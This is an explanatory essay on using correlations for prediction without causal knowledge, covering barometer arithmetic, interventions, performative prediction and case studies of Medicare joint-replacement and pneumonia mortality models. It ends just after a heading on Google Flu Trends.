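# Correlation without causal knowledge: its use for prediction and for finding latent variables

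## What prediction needs and where correlations come from

A correlation is a statistical association between two variables, so that knowing the value of one changes what to expect of the other. Tall parents tend to have tall children, and storms tend to follow a falling barometer. People can use correlations to make predictions and to find latent variables without knowing what causes what. For example, a car insurer can court customers with good credit scores because a good score predicts low risk, without assuming that the score affects how they drive. Latent variables are variables that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from ones they can. When several measurements rise and fall together and none of them plausibly affects the others, a latent variable may be influencing them all.

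Because correlation does not imply causation, changing one variable may do nothing to another that is correlated with it. Using correlations to predict or to find latent variables can fail in other ways. A forecast can fail because the association behind it has weakened or disappeared, and an inferred latent variable may be the wrong one or may not exist. Telling these failures apart takes a few ideas from probability theory, which one small example can introduce.

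### A barometer, a storm and the air pressure

A drop in air pressure makes a barometer fall and, shortly afterwards, brings a storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses this example, from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, to show how a regular sequence of events can mislead, since the barometer has no effect on the weather. Air pressure is a common cause, meaning a variable that influences two others and so can make them correlate. It is also a latent variable for someone who owns a barometer but has never heard of air pressure.

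Suppose that pressure is low on 30% of days. A storm follows on 70% of the low-pressure days and on 10% of the others. The barometer's needle falls on 90% of the low-pressure days and, because the instrument is imperfect, on 5% of the others. In 10,000 days there are then 3,000 with low pressure. The needle falls on 2,700 of these, and 1,890 of those 2,700 days bring a storm. On the remaining 7,000 days the needle falls 350 times, and 35 of those days bring a storm. The owner of the barometer, who sees only needle and weather, collects this record:

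| | Storm | No storm | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle fell | 1,925 | 1,125 | 3,050 |
| Needle did not fall | 875 | 6,075 | 6,950 |
| All days | 2,800 | 7,200 | 10,000 |

Dividing the four inner counts by 10,000 gives the joint distribution of needle and storm, which is the probability of each combination of their values. It contains everything the owner can learn by watching. Storms come on 28% of all days. The probability of a storm is 1,925 out of 3,050, or about 0.63, when the needle has fallen, and 875 out of 6,950, or about 0.13, when it has not. If needle and storm were independent, the probability of both would be the product of their separate probabilities, 0.305 × 0.28, or about 0.085. The actual probability is 0.1925, more than twice as high.

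The usual summary of such an association is the correlation coefficient r, which is the covariance of two variables (the average product of their deviations from their means) divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1. If we code a storm and a fallen needle as 1 and their absence as 0, r is about 0.52 here. The coefficient measures only the linear part of an association. For example, if X takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and Y is the square of X, then X completely determines Y, but r is zero.

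### The best forecast

Forecasting needs a standard of success, and the most common one is the average squared error. Take first a forecaster who must name a single number a for an uncertain quantity Y with no other information. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(Y − a)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − a)²

The first part is the variance of Y, which no choice of a can change. The second is zero when a equals the mean, so the mean is the best guess. If the forecaster sees another variable X before guessing, the same argument applies within each group of cases that share a value of X, and the best forecast for each group is the mean of Y in that group. Statisticians call this the conditional expectation of Y given X and write it as E[Y|X]. For an outcome coded 0 or 1, it is the probability that Y is 1 given X, so the best forecasts from the barometer are 0.63 and 0.13.

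The derivation makes no assumptions about causes. Shalizi's *Regression* (2015) notes that the result holds for predicting effects from causes, for predicting causes from effects, and when X and Y have no causal relation. According to the course notes *Conditional Expectation and The BLP*, no machine-learning algorithm, however advanced, can do better on average than the conditional expectation, which depends only on the joint distribution.

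Forecasts should therefore be the same in worlds that have the same joint distribution, even if the causes differ. The owner's record would look exactly as it does if falling needles caused storms, with a storm having probability 0.63 after a fall and 0.13 otherwise. It would also look the same if storms caused the needle to fall, on 69% of stormy days and 16% of calm ones. The counts are not evidence against this second explanation, though knowing that the needle moves first would be. In all three worlds the owner should expect a storm with probability 0.63 after a fall.

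Recording the pressure too would not by itself reveal the causal structure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a chain from X through Y to Z, the same chain reversed, and a common cause Y of both X and Z all imply the same pattern of dependence and independence. Choosing among them requires information beyond the probabilities, such as the order of events in time or the result of an experiment.

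### How much a correlation improves a forecast

In practice, forecasters have only a sample from the joint distribution, and estimating an arbitrary function E[Y|X] from a sample is hard, so they often use a straight line instead. The best line passes through the two means, and its slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Linear Regression as Prediction* (2022), this result does not assume that the true relation is linear, that anything follows a bell curve, or that the scatter is constant. If the relation is curved, this is still the best straight line, though a curve would predict better.

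A linear forecast leaves an expected squared error of (1 − r²)Var(Y), so it removes a share r² of the variance. At r = 0.5 that share is 25%. The typical error, the square root of the average squared error, falls by less. It is multiplied by √(1 − 0.25), about 0.87, so it shrinks by only 13%. The barometer, with r of 0.52, removes 27% of the variance and between 14% and 15% of the typical error.

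Kennaway (1998), in *Population statistics cannot be used for reliable individual prediction*, calculated how often one can correctly guess whether Y is above or below its mean from whether X is above or below its own. If X and Y follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the share of correct guesses is arccos(−r)/π. The last column of the table applies this formula.

| r | Variance removed | Typical error removed | Side of the mean guessed correctly |
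|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 2% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 40% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 56% | 86% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 86% | 95% |

Guessing blindly would be right half the time. Kennaway concludes that correlations of the size social scientists usually report are useless for reliable judgements about individuals, and compares a person who takes an aptitude test or applies for credit to a player in a biased lottery. The arithmetic is sound, but its importance depends on who is deciding and how much harm an error would do. A lender with 100,000 applicants profits from a modest bias in the lottery, just as a casino does. A ship's captain may sensibly stay in port when the probability of a storm is 0.63 and sail when it is 0.13, even though no storm will come on more than a third of the days with a 0.63 forecast. Kennaway's complaint is stronger for an applicant with sound finances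 who is rejected.

### Observing and intervening

Suppose someone pushes the needle down by hand. This is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it takes by itself. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the probability of Y after an intervention on X as P(Y | do(X = x)), to distinguish it from the ordinary conditional probability P(Y | X = x).

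The two can differ because an observed value carries information about its causes and an imposed value does not. When the needle falls by itself, the probability that pressure is low rises from 0.3 to 2,700 out of 3,050, or about 0.89, and the forecast of a storm rises with it. A hand on the needle cuts the link between pressure and reading. Pressure remains low with probability 0.3, so the probability of a storm is

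0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28

which is what it was before anyone touched the instrument. Had falling needles really caused storms, pushing the needle down would have raised the probability to 0.63. The three imagined worlds that agree on every forecast therefore disagree about interventions. Woodward (2007) builds a definition of causation on this difference: X causes Y if there are possible interventions on X under which X and Y would be correlated.

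Many variables predict an outcome that changing them would not affect. *Prediction vs causal inference* (Munafò, 2024) gives the example of yellow fingers, which may predict lung cancer because smoking both stains the fingers and causes the disease. Removing the stains would not reduce the risk of cancer. Leaving out a common cause of two variables, called a confounder, can badly distort an estimate of one's effect on the other. For prediction, however, a missing variable matters only insofar as including it might have improved the forecast, according to *Prediction vs. Causation in Regression Analysis* (Allison, 2014).

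### What a common cause leaves behind

A common cause like pressure in the barometer example produces a pattern in the joint distribution of all three variables. On low-pressure days, the needle falls 90% of the time, a storm comes 70% of the time, and both happen 63% of the time, which is exactly the product of the two probabilities. On other days, the separate probabilities are 5% and 10%, and the joint probability is 0.5%, again the product. The needle and the storm are therefore conditionally independent given pressure, which means that someone who already knows the pressure learns nothing more about either one from the other. Philosophers say that pressure "screens off" the needle from the storm.

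Checking for this requires no experiment. The philosopher Papineau points out that "controlling" for a variable in this sense only means looking at the right conditional probabilities. The check does require good measurements of the third variable. Air pressure varies continuously, and recording it only as "low" or "not low" would usually fail to screen off the needle completely, because a sharp drop of the needle would still indicate how low the pressure was. A leftover correlation can therefore mean that the proposed common cause is incomplete, or merely that it was measured crudely.

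When the common cause is latent, nobody can run the check directly, so we have to infer from the correlation what could have produced it. Different causes can produce the same correlation between two variables, as the barometer example shows. Suppose a hidden condition is present on 25% of days instead of 30%. Storms occur with probability 0.88 when it is present and 0.08 when it is absent, and the needle falls with probability of about 0.84 and 0.13 respectively. This condition also makes needle and storm conditionally independent, and it reproduces the owner's table exactly. A model with no hidden condition, in which the needle affects the weather, can reproduce the table exactly too. The joint distribution of two yes-or-no variables has three free numbers, while a model with a yes-or-no common cause has five: how often the cause occurs, and the probability of each of the two effects with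 and without it.

Observing more variables helps in inferring a latent one, because each new indicator (an observed variable taken as a sign of the latent one) adds correlations that the same hidden cause must also explain. Factor models use this to infer latent variables from many correlations at once. But the inference still depends on an assumption about structure, usually that the indicators do not influence one another and share no other cause.

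### Six origins of a correlation

A common cause is one explanation of a correlation among several. The essay *Correlation Does in Fact Imply Causation* argues that a correlation is either a coincidence or the sign of a fairly short causal chain, which may run in either direction or start from a common cause. This is close to a principle that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach published in 1956. Readers of the essay replied with counterexamples, and its author narrowed the claim. With their additions the list of possible origins has six entries:

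- **X causes Y.** Smokers develop lung cancer more often than non-smokers because smoking causes the disease.
- **Y causes X.** Towns with more fire damage may have more firefighters because the fires led the towns to hire them.
- **Common cause.** Ice cream sales and violent crime rise together because warm weather increases both.
- **Selection.** If a college admits applicants who excel at either sport or mathematics, the two talents can correlate negatively among its students even if they are unrelated among the applicants.
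- **Shared time trend.** The Moon is receding from the Earth while the Andromeda galaxy approaches the Milky Way, so the two distances correlate strongly over time without any connection between them.
- **Chance.** Someone who compares thousands of unrelated variables in a small sample will find some pairs that happen to match.

A correlation can have more than one of these origins, and r does not show which. The origin matters to a forecaster because it affects how long the correlation is likely to last. A correlation from chance will probably vanish in the next sample. One from selection holds only among cases chosen in the same way, and one from a shared trend ends when either trend turns. Correlations from the three causal origins are more likely to last, but they can also end.

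### Two conditions for predictive use

A forecaster can ignore causes as long as the variables have the same joint distribution in the data used to make the forecast and in the cases being forecast. The blog post *Generalisability, prediction, and causation* describes the ideal case, in which the data are a simple random sample of the cases on which the forecaster will use the model. The forecaster can then estimate the associations without knowing what causes them. Most forecasts fall short of this ideal because they concern a later time or another population, where the joint distribution may differ. Such a difference is called a distribution shift.

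Such a shift can spoil a forecast even when every causal link stays intact. Suppose the barometer's owner moves it to a region where pressure is low on 10% of days, but the instrument works as before and the chance of a storm at each level of pressure is the same. The probability of a storm after the needle falls drops from 0.63 to 0.50, because a larger share of the falls are false alarms, and r drops from 0.52 to 0.37. If the owner kept using the old probability, they would overestimate the danger after every fall. But if only the frequency of X changes, and Y still behaves as before at each value of X, then E[Y|X] is the same and remains the best forecast.

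The post argues that, without true random sampling, the best reason to expect a correlation to carry over is that stable causal relations produce it. People can use the rule that a red sky at night means good weather without knowing why it works, but there should be a reason, and knowing it might stop a traveller from relying on the rule in the tropics. Allison likewise finds it plausible that correct causal models would hold up better over time and across populations, but adds that people who need predictions now must work with the variables they have.

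The other condition is that acting on the forecast does not change the relation it relies on. Storm forecasts meet this condition because a captain who stays in port has no effect on the wind. But the condition fails for shipwrecks, which a falling barometer may predict well until captains start to heed it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) introduced the name for such cases. For example, a bank that judges an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. This is also a distribution shift, but using the forecast causes it, so data from before that use may not show it.

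*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work that followed. D(θ) is the distribution that results once people use a model with parameters θ. A model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower error on D(θ), so refitting it on new data would change nothing. It is performatively optimal if no other model θ′ has a lower error on D(θ′) than θ has on D(θ). In general neither property implies the other, and finding an optimal model is usually much harder than finding a stable one, because it requires knowing how people would respond to models nobody has used yet.

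People can also make a predictor less accurate by trying to improve their score on it. The number of books in a child's home correlates with later success at school. Munafò notes that the books may be only a marker of educated or supportive parents, in which case handing out books would not help the children. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that if a model used the number of books to predict students' success, families who learned of it could buy more. If the books are only a marker, their number then becomes a weaker sign of what the parents are like, and the predictions get worse even though nobody running the model mistook books for a cause.

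Sometimes people forecast an outcome in order to change it. Some school districts in the United States predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. The better the help works, the more of them graduate, and the less accurate the original predictions look.

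## Joint replacement and pneumonia: when a forecast is enough to decide

A ship's captain can use a barometer to decide whether to sail without knowing why the needle falls, because staying in port doesn't affect the weather. Doctors can use records of thousands of earlier patients to predict how the next one will fare, but their decisions often affect the outcome, so even an accurate forecast can be a bad guide. Economists who predicted which elderly patients would die too soon to benefit from a new hip or knee needed little more than a forecast. Researchers who predicted which patients would survive pneumonia also needed to know how treatment affected survival, because acting on their forecasts alone could have killed people who seemed to be at low risk.

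### The umbrella and the rain dance

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, argue that economists concentrate on causal questions and neglect decisions that need only a forecast. They imagine two policymakers who could both benefit from data about rain. One faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, so she needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work, so he needs to know only how likely rain is.

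To make this precise, let Y be the outcome (rain), X₀ the decision, and π(X₀, Y) the payoff, which the policymaker knows. Y may depend on X₀. The effect of the decision on the payoff then has two parts:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first part is the direct value of the action with the outcome held fixed. This value usually depends on Y, so estimating it requires a prediction. An umbrella, for example, is useful in rain but a nuisance in sunshine. The second part is the value of any change the action causes in the outcome, and estimating that change, ∂Y/∂X₀, requires causal knowledge. The same split applies to a yes-or-no decision, with differences in place of derivatives.

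An umbrella has no effect on rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and only the prediction part remains. For a rain dance, which has no value apart from the rain it might bring, ∂π/∂X₀ is zero and only the causal part remains. Suppose that getting soaked reduces someone's comfort by 10 units and carrying an umbrella reduces it by 2. The umbrella is then worth 8 units if it rains and −2 if it doesn't. If the probability of rain is p, its expected value is 8p − 2(1 − p), or 10p − 2, so the person should take it whenever p is above 0.2. A wrong theory of why clouds precede rain would not affect this decision as long as p was right.

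Such a decision uses only the forecast of Y, so the coefficients in the forecasting formula don't have to measure causal effects or even be unbiased. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a regression that estimates one coefficient as 1 ± 0.001 and another as 4 ± 10. The unbiased formula uses the 4, but that estimate is so noisy that a smaller number, perhaps zero, would probably forecast better. The lasso, a common machine-learning method, makes this kind of adjustment systematically by choosing coefficients that minimise the forecasting error plus a penalty on their size. The analyst sets the penalty by checking which value predicts best on data left out of the fitting. But the resulting coefficients provide little information about what causes what.

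### Who lives long enough to benefit

Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, pays for about 500,000 joint replacements a year, mostly of hips and knees. The surgery relieves osteoarthritis, which makes joints painful and stiff. It costs roughly $15,000 and is painful, and patients can remain significantly disabled for months. The benefits come later, so Kleinberg and colleagues call an operation futile if the patient dies soon after it. They asked whether doctors could have recognised such patients from information available before surgery.

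Kleinberg and colleagues had a sample of 7.4 million Medicare beneficiaries, of whom 98,090 had a hip or knee replaced in 2010. Of these patients, 1.4% died within a month of surgery and another 4.2% died between one and twelve months after it. The second figure is close to the yearly death rate of all Medicare beneficiaries, so the average operation was not futile. To find the operations that were futile, they used the lasso with 3,305 predictors from earlier insurance claims, including age, sex, illnesses and how these had developed, and past use of health care. They fitted the model on 65,395 patients and tested it on the other 32,695.

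Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month because surgical complications may have caused them. Counting those deaths would have mixed an effect of the decision into the outcome. They set the other limit at twelve months because earlier studies had found substantial disability six months after surgery but better results at twelve. Leaving out the first month makes the problem more like the umbrella case, where the decision doesn't affect the outcome, but the match is still incomplete. A complication may still kill a patient in the third month, and they acknowledge that some of the replacements may have followed fractures or other emergencies. For those patients, surgery may well have affected survival.

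Deaths were concentrated among the patients the model had ranked as high-risk. The paper's text gives a mortality of 56% for the riskiest 1%, but its table gives 43.5%. The table is probably right because, according to the text, this group also accounted for 10% of all futile operations. With a mortality of 43.5%, the group would account for 10.4% of the deaths, compared with 13% if its mortality were 56%.

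Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated giving the riskiest patients' operations to people who had not had a replacement but whose records met published Medicare guidelines for one, with several visits to doctors for osteoarthritis and several claims for physical therapy or joint injections. They started with people at this group's median predicted risk. Across all of Medicare, reallocating the operations of the riskiest 10% of patients would avert 10,512 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who, by the paper's count, would have lived. The last column of the table below gives the same comparison at other cut-offs.

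| Share of patients replaced | Observed mortality, months 1–12 | Futile operations averted per year | Other operations postponed for each futile one averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 1% | 43.5% | 1,984 | 1.5 |
| Riskiest 2% | 42.2% | 3,844 | 1.6 |
| Riskiest 5% | 35.8% | 8,061 | 2.0 |
| Riskiest 10% | 24.2% | 10,512 | 3.7 |

The count of 38,533 is slightly too high. The riskiest 10% are 49,045 patients a year. At a mortality of 24.2%, nearly 11,900 of these displaced patients would die and about 37,200 would live. The figure of 10,512 is probably lower than 11,900 because some of the substitutes would also die within the year.

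### Does a forecast of death measure benefit?

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) use this study to argue that pure prediction problems are rare. They mainly object that Kleinberg and colleagues predict who will die, not who will benefit, and so assume that all patients with the same risk of death gain equally. Someone who survives the year may have had severe complications, and people recover at different speeds. Patients also differ in how much they want the operation and how much risk they will accept, which the simulation doesn't take into account. Wang and colleagues add that nearly four people would lose their place for every futile operation averted, and they doubt that patients would accept a rule that is wrong about 80% of the time.

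Kleinberg and colleagues had anticipated part of this. If the patients at highest risk were also in the most pain, operating on them might be right despite the danger. So they compared patients at different levels of predicted risk and found no significant differences in physical therapy, joint injections or doctor's visits for hip or knee pain. This is decent evidence that high-risk patients did not need surgery more than others, but weaker evidence about how much surgery helps them, because all three measures describe patients before the operation. A frail patient who survives the year may still recover more slowly than a robust one with the same pain.

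The ratio of four to one is less damaging than it sounds, because the simulation doesn't reduce the number of operations. For everyone who waits, someone else with a painful joint gets surgery sooner and is more likely to live long enough to benefit. Whether that is fair to the person who waits is a moral question that a forecast can't settle. The ratio also falls to 1.5 to one if the algorithm reallocates only the riskiest 1% of operations. Wang and colleagues direct their criticism at a system in which an algorithm decides on all such operations, and concede that their criticism has less force at the 1% cut-off.

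The model may also underestimate the substitutes' risk. Wang and colleagues point out that the data leave out people who chose not to have surgery or couldn't get it, and the substitutes come from this group. The model estimates their risk from patients whom surgeons had accepted, but surgeons may have turned some of the substitutes down for reasons that don't appear in insurance claims.

Even so, deciding whether the operation is worth having takes little causal knowledge. The death rates come from people who had the operation, and nobody has to estimate how a patient who died after four months would have fared without it, because on any plausible answer the new joint did them little good. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version of this condition. Prediction alone can be enough when the people deciding already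 know enough to judge how good or bad each option would be.

Researchers disagree about how often this condition holds. Wang and colleagues report finding no application in which causal modelling was unnecessary for choosing the best intervention. But their review covered only machine-learning systems that make decisions about individual people, and people, unlike rain, respond to decisions. The condition fits some of Kleinberg and colleagues' further examples better than others. A worker deciding how much to save by predicting how long a spell of unemployment will last has something close to an umbrella problem. A city deciding which young people to help by predicting who is at highest risk does not, because the help is worth paying for only if it changes what happens to them.

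*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024), which shares two authors with the joint replacement study, makes a stronger case for such forecasts. It estimates that algorithms that help to decide on bail, medical tests, workplace inspections and college courses would each save the government more than they cost. It cites a simulation of bail decisions in New York City in which an algorithm reduced the number of people held before trial by up to 40% with no increase in crime or missed court dates. The paper recommends more research and careful evaluation rather than immediate adoption. One of its reservations is that records show how defendants behaved only if a judge released them. Economists call this the selective labels problem, and a severe form of it affected the pneumonia forecasts.

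### The asthma rule

Pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, at a cost of over $3 billion. In the 1990s a group of doctors and computer scientists, most of them in Pittsburgh, wanted to identify patients who could safely recover at home, which would be cheaper and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of predicting which patients would die. It used records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals, with 46 facts about each patient, such as age, breathing rate, blood tests and other illnesses. The researchers built the models on 9,847 cases and tested them on the remaining 4,352.

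The forecasts were good by the usual standards. About 11% of the test patients died, but among the 30% that each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died. Seven of the models could also identify a safest tenth, about 435 people, and at most two died in any of these groups. The eight models differed little in accuracy. Cooper and colleagues wrote that hospitals should validate such predictions carefully, preferably in randomised trials, before using them.

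One of the methods produced rules that people could read, such as one that classed patients under 23 with enough oxygen in their blood as low-risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that another rule gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This rule described a real pattern in the data, even though doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

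This explanation came from the doctors' knowledge of how hospitals work. The models could not have revealed it, because the 46 variables describe the patients and not their treatment. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for an AAAS talk, gives the doctors' account more tentatively and adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. A patient sent home might still benefit from an early diagnosis but would not receive intensive care. The records can't show how much each of these contributed to the lower mortality.

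### Accurate in the hospital, dangerous at home

The forecast could be correct and still lead to the wrong action, as these invented figures show. Suppose mortality depends on asthma and the place of treatment as follows.

| | Dies with usual hospital care | Dies at home | Deaths prevented per 100 admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 5% | 20% | 15 |
| No asthma | 11% | 13% | 2 |

Mortality in the hospital records is 5% and 11%. These figures are the right forecasts for new patients as long as hospitals keep treating them the same way. A hospital could use them to estimate how many of next winter's pneumonia patients will die, and an insurer could use them to decide how much money to set aside. But if the hospital starts sending low-risk patients home, it will begin with the asthmatics, and their mortality will rise from 5% to 20%. The hospital would be withdrawing care from the patients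 who gain most from it, because that care had made them look low-risk.

Admission is supposed to affect survival, so ∂Y/∂X₀ in the payoff formula is not zero, and this effect is the main reason to admit anyone. In Liu and colleagues' notation, Y(1) is the outcome if the hospital admits a patient and Y(0) is the outcome if it doesn't. Only one of these happens for each patient. The pneumonia models estimated E[Y(1)|X], the average outcome of admitted patients with characteristics X. Deciding whom to send home requires E[Y(0)|X], the risk at home, or better, E[Y(1)|X] − E[Y(0)|X], the average effect of admission on patients with those characteristics.

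The joint replacement data also contained only treated patients, but that decision depended on how long patients lived after treatment. The pneumonia decision depended on how patients would do without hospital treatment, and everyone in the database had received it. Statisticians can sometimes estimate a treatment's effect from ordinary records by comparing similar people who did and did not receive it. Liu and colleagues explain that this requires overlap, meaning that every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment. None of the 14,199 inpatients was treated at home, so neither statistical adjustment nor a larger sample of inpatients could have shown how they would have done there.

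Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe the rule-learning part of the project in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. They acknowledge that any model built on these data assumes that patients with very low mortality in hospital would do no worse at home. They therefore labelled their two classes "low risk" and "high risk" instead of "home" and "hospital", and planned to check the assumption using a study that included outpatients.

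Sending home someone who then dies is far worse than admitting someone who would have recovered anyway, so they also penalised the first error more heavily. When the two errors counted equally, the program classified 90% of the test patients correctly, but nearly 10% of those it called low-risk died. When the first error counted 30 times as much, accuracy fell to 45%, but mortality among the patients it called low-risk fell to 1%, the level the doctors wanted. This is how a forecaster should adapt a prediction to a decision, but it could not help with asthma, because the penalty applied only to deaths in the hospital records, which did not include the deaths that the asthma rule might cause.

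The project's most accurate models were neural networks, whose workings people can't easily inspect. Caruana and colleagues report that on one of the pneumonia datasets, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers still judged the neural networks too risky to try on patients and chose logistic regression.

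The researchers could have corrected the networks for asthma, for instance by removing that variable and retraining them, but the networks might have contained other errors of the same kind. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially vigorous treatment, a network could have rated pregnancy as protective without anyone noticing. The logistic regression model had the same error for asthma, but the researchers could see the negative weight and change it.

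Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the same data two decades later with a type of model that shows each variable's contribution as a graph. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843. Asthma again appeared to reduce the risk of death, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that patients with these conditions also get earlier and more aggressive care. An expert can delete these terms or redraw the graphs, but the new values come from medical knowledge, because the data contain no patients treated at home. Inspection works best when an error is obvious. If good care had made a very dangerous condition look moderately dangerous, the graph would have seemed reasonable and the error might have gone unnoticed.

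### Forecasts that bring about what they predict

If a hospital had adopted the asthma rule and counted the deaths among patients it sent home, those deaths would have contradicted the rule's forecasts. But some harmful forecasts look better after people start to use them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital decides to reserve the therapy for those with the best chance of surviving six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so it would have helped these patients most.

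Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive for six months. Without it, 55 of the slow group and 20 of the fast group would. If the hospital treats everyone, 100 people survive, and predicting survival from tumour growth gives an AUC of 0.60. If it then treats only the slow group, 60 of the slow group and 20 of the fast group survive. Twenty more people die, but the AUC rises to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups. Someone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

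van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is no freak result. They consider a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one and now decides by a forecast based on a single yes-or-no feature. If the treatment helps both groups and the hospital gives it to those with the better forecast, the AUC can't fall. Whether patients are better off depends on what the hospital did before. If it used to treat everyone, some patients have lost a useful treatment. If it used to treat no one, some have gained one. The AUC can also fall because a model is doing good, as when doctors give an effective new treatment to high-risk patients and fewer of them die.

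Calibration is another common check. A model is calibrated if the outcome occurs in 40% of the patients to whom it assigns a probability of 40%, and likewise for every other probability. This check would reveal a problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for the same simple setting, that a model can be calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment has no effect, so a useful model must lose its calibration. Their proofs don't cover hospitals where treatment already varied from patient to patient before the model was introduced, as it usually does. The researchers leave that case to later work.

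Retraining a model on new data can make the problem worse. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, illustrate this with ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In their hypothetical example, a hospital withholds ECMO from anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital withholds ECMO from them, they die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. Each later round of data confirms the forecast. The model is now performatively stable, but it may be far from the best one the hospital could have. If ECMO improved enough to save such patients, the hospital couldn't learn this from its data, because none of them would receive it.

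Even when acting on a forecast doesn't change the outcome, it can remove the evidence needed to check the forecast. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that transform the outcome from "operative" ones, which change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, nobody can tell this case from one in which treatment would have worked. As a partial remedy, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. These patients provide some evidence of how untreated patients would have fared with treatment, although doctors may have had good reasons to treat them in particular.

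Acting on a forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicted, as when schools successfully help students who seemed unlikely to graduate. In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, the patient's blood pressure does not drop, and the prediction looks like a false alarm. A hospital might therefore abandon a useful model.

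Balcarcel et al. and van Amsterdam et al. both recommend cluster-randomised trials, in which researchers randomly choose which doctors, teams or hospitals receive the model, then compare how the patients fare. These trials measure the model's effect on patients, but they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. The alternative is to predict a patient's outcome under each available treatment. That requires either data from randomised trials or the assumption that the records contain every important reason why doctors chose one treatment over another.

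Liu and colleagues extend the argument beyond medicine. They treat introducing a forecasting system as a policy change whose effects depend on what people do with the forecasts. They report that a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial, while an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested little or no benefit. They also warn against models fitted to past cases in which some people received help and others didn't. Such a model averages over the mix of help available at the time, so its forecasts can become inaccurate when the help expands or ends, even if the people are the same.

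Ranking people by risk may still be right when the aim is to help those in greatest need. But the people at highest risk are not always the ones who would benefit most from help. Liu and colleagues argue that institutions should decide openly whether to aim for the greatest need or the greatest benefit.

### A test for a new decision

Someone who has an accurate forecast and wants to act on it can ask four questions.

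1. Would the best action be different if the outcome were different? If not, the forecast is irrelevant to the decision.
2. Could the action change the outcome? If it can't, a forecast is enough for as long as the correlation behind it lasts. If it can, the decision also requires an estimate of how large the change would be for different people.
3. How were the people in the data treated? The forecast describes what happens under that treatment. It can't show what would happen to them under another one.
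4. What will the records look like once people act on the forecast? If the action affects the outcome, accuracy is no longer a measure of success, and someone has to compare results with and without the forecast.

The same forecast can be enough for one decision but not for another. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to a hospital within 30 days of leaving it. About 9% did, and one patient with 40 earlier visits had a predicted probability of 93%. A manager could use such forecasts to decide how many beds to keep free next month, because keeping a bed free has little influence on whether a former patient falls ill again. The manager should still check that doctors don't admit people more readily when beds are empty.

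Suppose the manager instead wants to send a nurse to the homes of the patients with the highest predictions. The purpose of a visit is to prevent a return, so the second question now has a different answer. The patient at 93% may come back whatever the nurse does, while another at 20% may only need help with taking medicines correctly. The manager can't learn from the forecast which of them to visit, but could from a trial that assigned visits at random. If the visits worked, the original forecasts would then be too high.

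## Google Flu Trends: a correlation that stopped holding

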